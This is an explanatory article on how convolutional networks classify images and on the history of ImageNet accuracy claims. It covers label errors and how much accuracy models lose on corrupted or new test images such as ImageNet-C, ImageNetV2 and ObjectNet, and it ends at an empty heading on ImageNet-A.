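# Brittle features and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and robust vision in convolutional networks

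## What are convolutional networks, ImageNet and robustness?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that classifies images by passing them through layers of small filters learned from labelled examples. These networks became the standard tool for recognising objects in photographs after one of them won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual competition in naming the objects in pictures. In 2015 researchers reported networks with a lower error rate on the challenge's images than a human annotator. But accuracy fell sharply when other researchers blurred the images, swapped them for drawings or photographs from odd angles, or changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The networks lacked robustness, which is the degree to which a model stays accurate when images change in ways that leave the object recognisable to people.

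### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, which give the intensity of red, green and blue at every pixel. A layer in which every output depends on every pixel treats all its inputs alike and does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A convolution uses this information by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, called the feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, so the filter responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image.

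Take a tiny black-and-white image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, that contains a single vertical line:

```
image             filter         feature map

0 1 0 0 0 0       -1  2 -1        6 -3  0  0
0 1 0 0 0 0       -1  2 -1        6 -3  0  0
0 1 0 0 0 0       -1  2 -1        6 -3  0  0
0 1 0 0 0 0                       6 -3  0  0
0 1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 0
```

When the filter is over the top-left corner, the white line lies under the three 2s and the sum is 6. One step to the right, the line lies under the left-hand column of −1s and the sum is −3. In the remaining positions along the row, the filter covers only black pixels and the sum is 0. A filter three pixels wide fits into six columns at 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 positions, so the feature map is smaller than the image. On an all-white image, the positive and negative weights would cancel, so every entry would be 0. This filter responds to thin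 bright vertical lines, not to overall brightness.

Most networks then set the negative entries to zero and apply pooling, which shrinks the feature map by summarising small regions. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each region. With two-by-two blocks, the feature map above shrinks to two rows, both 6, 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, each row of the feature map becomes −3, 6, −3, 0, but the pooled rows are still 6, 0 because the 6 stays inside the left-hand block. If the line moves one pixel further, the pooled rows change to 0, 6. A single round of pooling therefore makes a network insensitive only to small shifts, and Dumoulin and Visin claim no more than that. Several rounds discard more information about position, and many later networks average each final feature map into one number, which records how strongly a pattern appears in the image but not where.

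A working network has many layers, each with many filters. Filters in the second layer slide over the feature maps of the first, so they can respond to combinations of simple patterns, such as two lines that meet in a corner, and later layers combine those combinations. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, describes the 2012 winner, usually called AlexNet. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, in steps of four pixels. Four more convolutional layers follow, with between 256 and 384 filters each, and max pooling comes after the first, second and fifth layers. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, merge the results. The last of them produces 1,000 scores, one for each class,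 and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training sets AlexNet's 60 million adjustable parameters. It starts with random weights and changes them step by step to raise the probability of the correct label across the training images. This objective includes no information about the object except its label, so a pattern of pixels gains influence if it helps predict the label, whether or not a person would consider it part of the object.

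The vision transformer, a later design, drops most of the convolutional machinery. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches (196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a 224 by 224 image), turned each patch into a list of numbers with its position encoded, and let every patch exchange information with every other. A convolutional filter is built to combine neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer has to learn from data how the patches relate in space. OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models, which learned to match images with their captions, included both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

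### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled images, arranged according to WordNet, a database that groups English words with their synonyms. ImageNet accuracy nearly always means accuracy on a smaller set made for the ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 onwards this set had 1,000 non-overlapping classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images and exactly 50 validation images. Many classes are everyday things, but 120 are dog breeds.

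The organisers collected the images from the web by sending each class's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, sometimes with a broader term attached ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). They repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then compared each candidate with a definition of the class and voted on whether it showed the object. The result is a very large sample of what people photograph and put online, filtered by what search engines return for a noun, so it does not represent how the object looks everywhere people might see it.

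Each image has a single label, even if it shows several things. The simplest measure, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class matches that label. This can be unfair. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple, where an algorithm has no way to know which of the two it should name. The challenge therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose label is missing from all five. If *C*ᵢ is the label of image *i* and *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢ₅ are the five guesses, then over *N* images

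$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where *d* is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. Suppose the label is "whippet" and the network ranks Italian greyhound first and whippet third. The image counts as a mistake for top-1 accuracy and as a success for top-5 error. High is good for one measure and low is good for the other, and the two do not add up to 100%. Competition results from 2012 onwards use top-5 error; most later work on robustness uses top-1 accuracy.

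The organisers published the labels for the validation images but withheld those for the test images, so researchers outside the competition normally use the 50,000 validation images as their test set.

### Why a test from the same source hides shared cues

The training images came from the existing ImageNet collection. For validation and testing, the organisers gathered more images by the same procedure and divided them at random. They also committed to removing any duplicates from the training data, according to ImageNet (2012). The validation images are therefore new to the network, and a network that had only memorised its training images would fail on them. But both sets of images came from similar queries to similar search engines, and were taken by photographers with the same habits. Any regularity that these habits produce in the training images also appears in the validation images.

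Suppose someone trains a network to tell teapots from watering cans, using equal numbers of each. In the training images, 95% of the watering cans stand on grass and 95% of the teapots stand indoors. The rule "grass means watering can" is right for 95% of these images, and for about 95% of new images from the same search. A rule based on the shape of the spout and handle, which fails on 5% of images because of awkward angles, also scores 95%. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two rules, and more test images from the same search would only measure the same figure more precisely. A researcher who already suspected the grass rule could check the few indoor watering cans separately, but the overall accuracy doesn't show those results. If every watering can were photographed indoors and every teapot on a lawn, the grass rule would score 0%, while the shape rule would still score 95%.

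Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a real version with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these images by at least three cues: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain network of three fully connected layers did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, so it had learned to sort them by location.

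Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this particular shortcut. The advantage is narrow, because sliding the same filter over the whole image makes it hard for the network to use an object's position but doesn't stop a filter from responding to grass.

### Distribution shift and brittle features

To distinguish between rules that agree on images from the same source as the training data, researchers need test images that differ systematically from the training images. A distribution shift is such a difference in which the labels keep their meaning. For example, a teapot on a lawn is still a teapot. The tests fall into three families, which differ mainly in where the change comes from.

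Common corruptions are artificial degradations of existing test images, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression. A program alters each image and leaves its label unchanged. One widely used set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the standard ImageNet test images. Since the clean and corrupted images show the same scene, any loss of accuracy is due to the corruption alone. A weakness of this method is that simulated fog may not look much like real fog.

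A natural distribution shift comes from collecting different real images, such as new photographs, sketches or unusual viewpoints. Such tests are closer to what a model would meet in use, but the new images can differ from the old ones in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused the errors. ObjectNet, one of the examples that Geirhos and colleagues list, controls background, rotation and viewpoint so that testers can separate their effects. ImageNet-A, another of their examples, consists of natural images that several leading models consistently misclassified. A low score on it reflects performance on hard cases and should not be used to estimate performance on ordinary new photographs.

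An adversarial example is an image with a small change computed to make a model misclassify it. The altered image may look identical to the original. Blurring is applied the same way regardless of the model being tested, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the change that most harms a specific model. Accuracy under blur is therefore an average over changes chosen without regard to the model, while accuracy under attack is closer to a worst case.

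How much accuracy a model loses under any of these tests depends on its features. A feature here is any property of an image that the network computes from the pixels and uses to score the classes, such as a thin vertical line, a patch of green texture or the outline of a spout. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. The grass is a shortcut feature, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the same failure in real networks that recognise cows on grassland but misclassify them on a beach.

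"Brittle feature" is the wider term. It covers any feature that stops being predictive under changes that leave the object recognisable to people. Suppose most of the teapots have a finely crackled glaze and the network uses the crackle to identify them. Unlike the grass, the glaze is part of the object and stays with it in any setting. A slight blur would remove the crackle, though, and a person would still recognise the teapot. The boundary between the two terms is not sharp, because Geirhos and colleagues count as a shortcut any feature that helps on images from the same source and fails on shifted ones, which would include the crackle if the test set were blurred. The distinction is still useful for choosing remedies. Photographs from more varied places would break the link between grass and watering cans, but they would not stop the network from relying on the crackle. For that, the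 network would need to use a coarser feature, such as the outline.

Both definitions depend on human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder". They ask that a good test have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out, for instance, testing a classifier of natural images on white noise. A network's failure on a blurred image is not evidence of a brittle feature if the blur is so heavy that people can no longer name the object.

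## Did convolutional networks surpass humans on ImageNet in 2015?

Convolutional networks surpassed humans on ImageNet in 2015 only in a narrow sense. Several networks combined had a lower top-5 error than one trained annotator, and the first such gap was 0.16 percentage points. When later researchers tested more people and corrected the labels, people outperformed the 2015 networks.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

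In 2011 the winner of the ImageNet challenge had a top-5 error of 25.8%. A year later AlexNet, a convolutional network, won with 16.4%, while the runner-up, which did not use a convolutional network, had an error of 26.2%. Most teams then switched to convolutional networks. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and to 6.66% in 2014, when GoogLeNet won.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) claimed to have passed human performance in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. In February they reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, against a published human error of 5.1%. Their networks multiplied the negative entries of a feature map by a small learned number instead of setting them to zero, which lowered the error from 6.51% to 6.28% in one large network. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% in the same month and made the same comparison with people. In December, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described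 the winner of that year's challenge in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Their residual networks, or ResNets, had up to 152 layers and reached 3.57%.

Each of these 2015 figures combines the results of several networks. The 4.94% came from six networks, each run on every image at several sizes and in mirror image. The best single network had a 5.71% error on the validation images, worse than the human figure.

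### Where the human figure came from

Russakovsky and colleagues measured human error to compare it with GoogLeNet's. They built a web page that showed one test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with similar classes next to each other and 13 training images of each class. The annotator could scroll or search the list and picked five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right class was on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who practised first.

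The first annotator practised on 500 validation images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct class in the list. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the study, writes on his website that the labelling took "a lot of learning about dog breeds".

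Later papers quote the first annotator's 5.1% error rate and leave out the second annotator's 12.0%. If the second annotator were the standard, the 2013 winner would already have surpassed humans.

The annotator's sample is also small. An error of 5.1% on 1,500 images is 76 mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%, and the networks' 4.94% falls well inside that range. The gap between the two figures amounts to about two images in 1,500, and the networks' error was measured on all 100,000 test images rather than on the 1,500 the annotator saw. The comparison with GoogLeNet was sounder because both labelled the same 1,500 images. The annotator's error was 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8%, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

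The 2015 comparison also compared an ensemble of networks with one person. Both annotators had labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these, while GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 4.9%. The 2.4% figure overstates how accurate the pair would have been together, since they would have had to choose between their answers without being told which was right, but it shows that they tended to err on different images.

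### What people and networks got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors of the first annotator and of GoogLeNet one by one. These were the main causes:

| Cause of the error | Annotator (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Did not know the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example images of the class | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the image | 12 | 24 |
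| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Most of the annotator's errors came from not knowing dog breeds or the class list. Someone who mistakes a Kelpie for another breed has still recognized a dog. GoogLeNet was much better at breeds, but 41 of its errors involved small objects, filters or depictions, which accounted for none of the annotator's errors. The weakness that later robustness tests measured was therefore already visible in 2014, in ordinary test images. It had little effect on the overall score because few of those images had filters or showed drawings.

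He and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own results. Their networks made no top-5 errors in 113 classes but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They warned that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily.

### What the labels reward

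All these error rates were calculated as if ImageNet's labels were correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) showed how the labelling procedure produced wrong labels. The original workers judged one proposed class at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a feather boa or "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes are also near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

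To make better labels, Beyer and colleagues collected candidate classes for each validation image from six models. They kept the original label where all six models predicted it. Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 images, marking every class present from up to eight candidates. A model's top prediction counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. By this measure, ImageNet's original labels were correct 90.02% of the time, and two models from that time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored about 90.5%. The largest ResNet from 2015 scored 84.8%. Raters saw only the original label and classes that at least one model had predicted, so the new labels can still miss an object that none of the models predicted.

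The same study found that networks had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is an ImageNet class. A model that picked one of the correct names at random would match the official label for about 30% of the "desktop computer" images. Noisy Student matched 71%, and VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, already matched 60%. These models must have learned something about which name ImageNet tends to give such scenes, which raised their scores for reasons unrelated to recognising a computer. Allowing five guesses reduces the problem for a human annotator but doesn't remove it when a scene contains many classes.

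### A fairer contest

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the human experiment on a larger scale. Three of the researchers first reviewed every top guess that 72 models made on about 40,000 images and recorded which were correct. The team scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and accepts any class that appears in the image. This removes a quirk of top-5 error. ImageNet has five turtle classes, so under top-5 error a model that recognizes a turtle can list all five and always be marked correct.

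Five labellers, who all co-wrote the paper, trained on validation images that were not in the test. They drilled the hard animal families, consulted a dog-show judge and wrote a guide to the class distinctions. During the test they could look at 100 example images per class, compared with 13 for the 2014 annotators. Each labelled 2,000 images. Their accuracy on the 1,000 that came from ImageNet ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. The best model, which had trained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet, scored 95.5%. The five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015.

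On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, every labeller scored at least 97%, against 95.0% for the best model. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight.

The other 1,000 images came from ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had built by closely following the original collection procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The labellers had not trained on it, yet each scored within one percentage point of their ImageNet result, while every model lost 5 to 8 points. The new images were therefore not much harder to recognise, at least for trained people.

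The labellers had some advantages. Three of them had seen the test images while reviewing the models' guesses, although at least six months earlier. The other two had not, and they still scored 95.7% and 97.3%. Bias is harder to rule out because the labellers also decided where one class ends and the next begins, though they limited it by hiding their own answers during the final review and mixing in guesses from models. Their lead over the 2015 networks also reflects different scoring and far more thorough preparation than the 2014 annotators had. Still, the 5.1% error rate underestimated how well a well-prepared person can do.

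Models passed the best of these labellers soon afterwards. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet images. A panel of five found that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the label was wrong or the image was ambiguous. One model had answered "bagel" to a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". A person who knew the classes would find about 40% of the remaining 378 answers obviously wrong.

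With the updated labels, the best human from 2020 scored 97.4% on the shared 1,000 images, the transformer 97.8% and a second model, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. The models' lead came from images of animals and other organisms, where Greedy Soups scored 98.4% and the person 95.4%. On objects, the person scored 99.0% and Greedy Soups 98.8%, which is effectively a tie because the difference is about one picture out of roughly 590. The transformer was also trained on JFT-3B, an image collection outside ImageNet, so its result is weak evidence of what the networks of 2015 could do.

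### How many labels are wrong?

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong, based on five bad ones among their 1,500 images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller later put the figure at 6% or more of the validation set. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators review all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from several models, and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong. They found no ImageNet class in nearly 1,900 images and an incorrect label on about 4,150 others. A third of all images show objects from more than one class.

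The 12% is also open to dispute, because the annotators were not experts on wildlife and the models' suggestions may have swayed them. Volkov and colleagues report that on a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. Even so, every later estimate is much larger than the 0.16 points that separated network and annotator in February 2015. A wrong label doesn't always lower a network's top-5 score. For instance, one picture of a sidewinder is labeled as a Saharan horned viper, a nearly identical snake, and a network that lists both snakes still gets the point.

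Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet has almost stopped rising. Vasudevan and colleagues cite 91.0% for the best model they tested in 2022, and the best of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested in 2026, EVA-02, scored 91.3%. Correcting the test labels raises EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, but it raises the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also accepts images, from 72.5% to 77.6%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which depend less on labelled training are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. The desktop computer example is consistent with this, because a model trained on ImageNet's labels also learns the dataset's labelling conventions, so the original test overstates its lead over a model that never learned them.

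Wrong labels are a bigger problem in test sets built from images on which models fail, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of the 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images it could match to the new annotations have no correct label. Volkov and colleagues studied ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that older models misclassified. When two very different recent models gave the same answer, it contradicted the ImageNet-A label 14.8% of the time. On ImageNet images of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.6% of the time, judged by corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to label error, but some of it could be shared mistakes by the two models, which are more likely on unusual images. Low scores on such sets therefore exaggerate how often models fail, though not by enough to explain a collapse in accuracy.

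### What "surpassed humans" can mean

By December 2015, one version of the claim held up. The ResNet ensemble's error rate of 3.57% was below the whole margin of error around 5.1%, the rate for the better of the two annotators in the 2014 study. Within five guesses, the ensemble therefore matched ImageNet's labels more often than that annotator did. This is a real achievement, since the task includes telling 120 breeds of dog apart and few people could do as well without weeks of study.

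Human error on ImageNet depends on practice. It was 12.0% for someone who practised on 100 images and 5.1% for someone who practised on 500, so the 2015 result can't mean that the networks had passed a fixed human limit. Nor can it mean that they saw objects better than people do, because any cue shared by the test and training images could improve their scores. The labellers' scores held steady on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, which suggests that they relied on something that carried over, whereas part of what the networks had learned did not.

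## How much accuracy did they lose when the images changed?

The networks lost anywhere from about 11 percentage points to nearly all of their accuracy, depending on how the new images differed from ImageNet's. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, correctly classified 76% of ordinary ImageNet images but only about 39% of the same images after artificial corruption. More accurate networks did better on nearly every test, though usually by about as much as their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

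### People and networks on degraded images

*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested whether degraded images are as hard for people as for networks by giving both the same task. The task was to identify ten dog breeds from ImageNet, which are hard to tell apart but few enough to learn in minutes. Fifteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers studied 25 photographs of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They averaged 92.9% on clean images, excluding one person who scored 8%. Three networks already trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, learned the breeds from the same 250 photographs.

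The researchers then degraded 200 test images at five strengths. Half got Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and half got Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Every viewer started with the most degraded version of an image and saw a clearer one only after a wrong answer, so nobody could recognise an image from a clearer version seen earlier. The networks followed the same procedure.

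People and networks were about equally accurate on clean images, but people were much more accurate on degraded ones. Extra training on blurred or noisy images made the networks more accurate, but still much less accurate than people. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, and the networks did the opposite. When the distortion was strongest, networks without the extra training assigned most images to one or two breeds, which suggests that the distortion activated features the networks associated with those breeds.

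The people in this experiment had as much time as they wanted. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, removed that advantage by showing each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits processing in the brain. They also replaced the dog breeds with 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. To get a network's probability for a category, they added up its probabilities for the ImageNet classes in that category. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six observers, who gave 82,880 answers in total.

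People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and on images with altered colours. People were slightly more accurate at low contrast, and much more accurate under blur, rotation, random noise and a filter that leaves only fine detail. As in the dog experiment, the networks' wrong answers clustered in a few categories. ResNet-152, for instance, classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle.

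Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images. Each one beat people on the distortion it had trained on, so the network's design did not prevent it from recognising objects in noise. But the skill did not transfer, even between similar kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. Both look like speckle to a person, yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored no better than chance on uniform noise.

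Adding more distortions to the training did not fix this. Networks trained on every distortion except one of the two noises scored 11–14% on the missing one. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The human results for salt-and-pepper noise come only from informal comparisons, so the human side of this contrast is less certain. But the networks had clearly learned to cope with a particular pattern of noise and could not recognise the objects when the pattern changed.

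### ImageNet-C: the same images with 15 corruptions

If training on a distortion can hide the weakness, a useful test needs distortions that the network hasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C for this purpose and asked researchers not to train on its corruptions. The set applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

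- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the errors would give most weight to the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. If *E* is the top-1 error of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

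$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, which looks like solid progress.

But a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will probably make fewer on corrupted ones too. To measure only the damage from the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

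$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The two measures can differ widely. Under JPEG compression, for example, ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet but lost more accuracy relative to clean images. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error was 60.7% and ResNet-50's about 46.7%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%. On clean images, AlexNet's error was 43.5% and ResNet-50's 23.9%. Compression therefore added 17.2 points to AlexNet's error and 22.8 points to ResNet-50's, which makes ResNet-50's relative corruption error 22.8 / 17.2, or about 133% (the published figure is 132% because of rounding).

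The table gives the same measures for other corruptions. The ResNet-50 errors come from multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's errors, so they are approximate.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77% | 132% |
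| Fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66% | 79% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 73.5% | 89% | 126% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80% | 104% |
| Average of all 15 | 78.9% | 61.0% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

ResNet-50's accuracy was 19.6 points higher than AlexNet's on clean images and 17.9 points higher on corrupted ones. Its better clean accuracy can therefore account for its entire advantage under corruption, which is why its mCE was almost a quarter lower than AlexNet's while its relative mCE was slightly higher.

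The relative measure has its own bias, because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. It was right on 56.5% of clean images and 21.1% of corrupted ones, so it kept 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 kept 51%. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, robustness improved between 2012 and 2015, but ResNet-50 still failed on 61% of corrupted images, which is far from robust. Some later designs improved on both published measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

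Hendrycks and Dietterich call the "superhuman" classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman". They didn't test people on ImageNet-C, so the evidence for this has to come from experiments like the two above, which cover blur and noise but not snow, frost or JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that classifiers were unstable under much milder changes. When they gradually resized an image over a sequence of frames, ResNet-18 changed its top prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

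### ImageNetV2: new photographs from the same source

A network that fails on simulated snow might still do well on any ordinary photograph. Recht and colleagues tested whether networks do well on new ordinary photographs by building ImageNetV2. They searched Flickr for images from about the same years as ImageNet's and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions that ImageNet's workers had received. ImageNetV2 has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

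Every model lost accuracy:

| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | ImageNetV2 top-1 accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best on ImageNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to what the winner of the 2013 challenge had scored on the original images. Fisher vectors, an older method that doesn't use convolutional networks, lost about as much accuracy.

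Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the models barely changed on the new images, and each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2. This is evidence against overfitting to the test as an explanation for the lost accuracy. For years, researchers had used the same 50,000 validation images to decide which designs to keep. If this had favoured designs that happened to suit those images, later models, which had gone through more rounds of selection, should have gained less on new ones. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't rule out a penalty that affected all models equally.

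"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that the new images were slightly harder. Each image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. On a set of the images with the highest selection frequencies, the models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet. On a set with a minimum frequency of 70%, they scored 3.2 points lower than on ImageNet, and on ImageNetV2 itself, which matched ImageNet's own selection frequencies, they scored 11.8 points lower. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool, so details of the selection affected accuracy more than several years of better network designs.

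### Were the ImageNetV2 images really comparable?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching the selection frequencies did not make the two sets equally hard, as intended, because about ten workers judged each image and the measured frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to matching a pile of rigged coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look identical to the rigged ones until they are flipped again.

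ImageNet's images had already passed a strict filter, while the Flickr pool contained many more doubtful images. When eight of ten workers accepted a Flickr image, that score was therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet image. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead.

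The researchers estimated how the models would have scored if the two sets had matched. Reweighting the images by the new frequencies reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Judgments from 40 workers are still noisy, so the researchers also modeled the remaining noise, which reduced the estimated loss to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

So most of the loss on ImageNetV2 comes from images that are less obvious examples of their class. But the networks still lost more accuracy than people did, since the trained labellers of 2020 stayed within one point of their ImageNet accuracy on the new images. The networks' loss was smaller under the labellers' multi-label scoring, which suggests that some of their top-1 "mistakes" were reasonable answers.

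### ObjectNet: unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints

ImageNetV2 still reflected the habits of people who post photographs online. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was designed to avoid these habits by randomising the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers took the 50,000 photographs with a mobile app, and the images cover 313 categories. Of these categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's, so networks trained on ImageNet can be tested on them without further training. Barbu and colleagues released no training images, because images from the same collection could share cues with the test images.

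*ObjectNet* reports a 40–45% drop in accuracy compared with other benchmarks. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) says that people generally have no trouble with the images, though a few are confusing.

Some of the drop came from other objects in the picture. To separate this effect from that of unusual poses, later researchers drew a box around the labelled object and showed the network only the contents. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that this raised accuracy by about 10 points. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found a gain of 10–15 points over the originally published scores, and 20–30 points when the same code produced both the cropped and uncropped results. The second comparison is more reliable because only the crop changed. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

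*Contemplating real-world object classification* notes that adding 25 points to the best published scores would still leave them below the ImageNet level. Cropping also gives the network help it doesn't get on ImageNet, because a person has already found the object. Perhaps half of the original drop was due to other things in the picture, and much of the rest probably reflects real difficulty with unfamiliar poses and viewpoints.

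### ImageNet-A: images that one network got wrong

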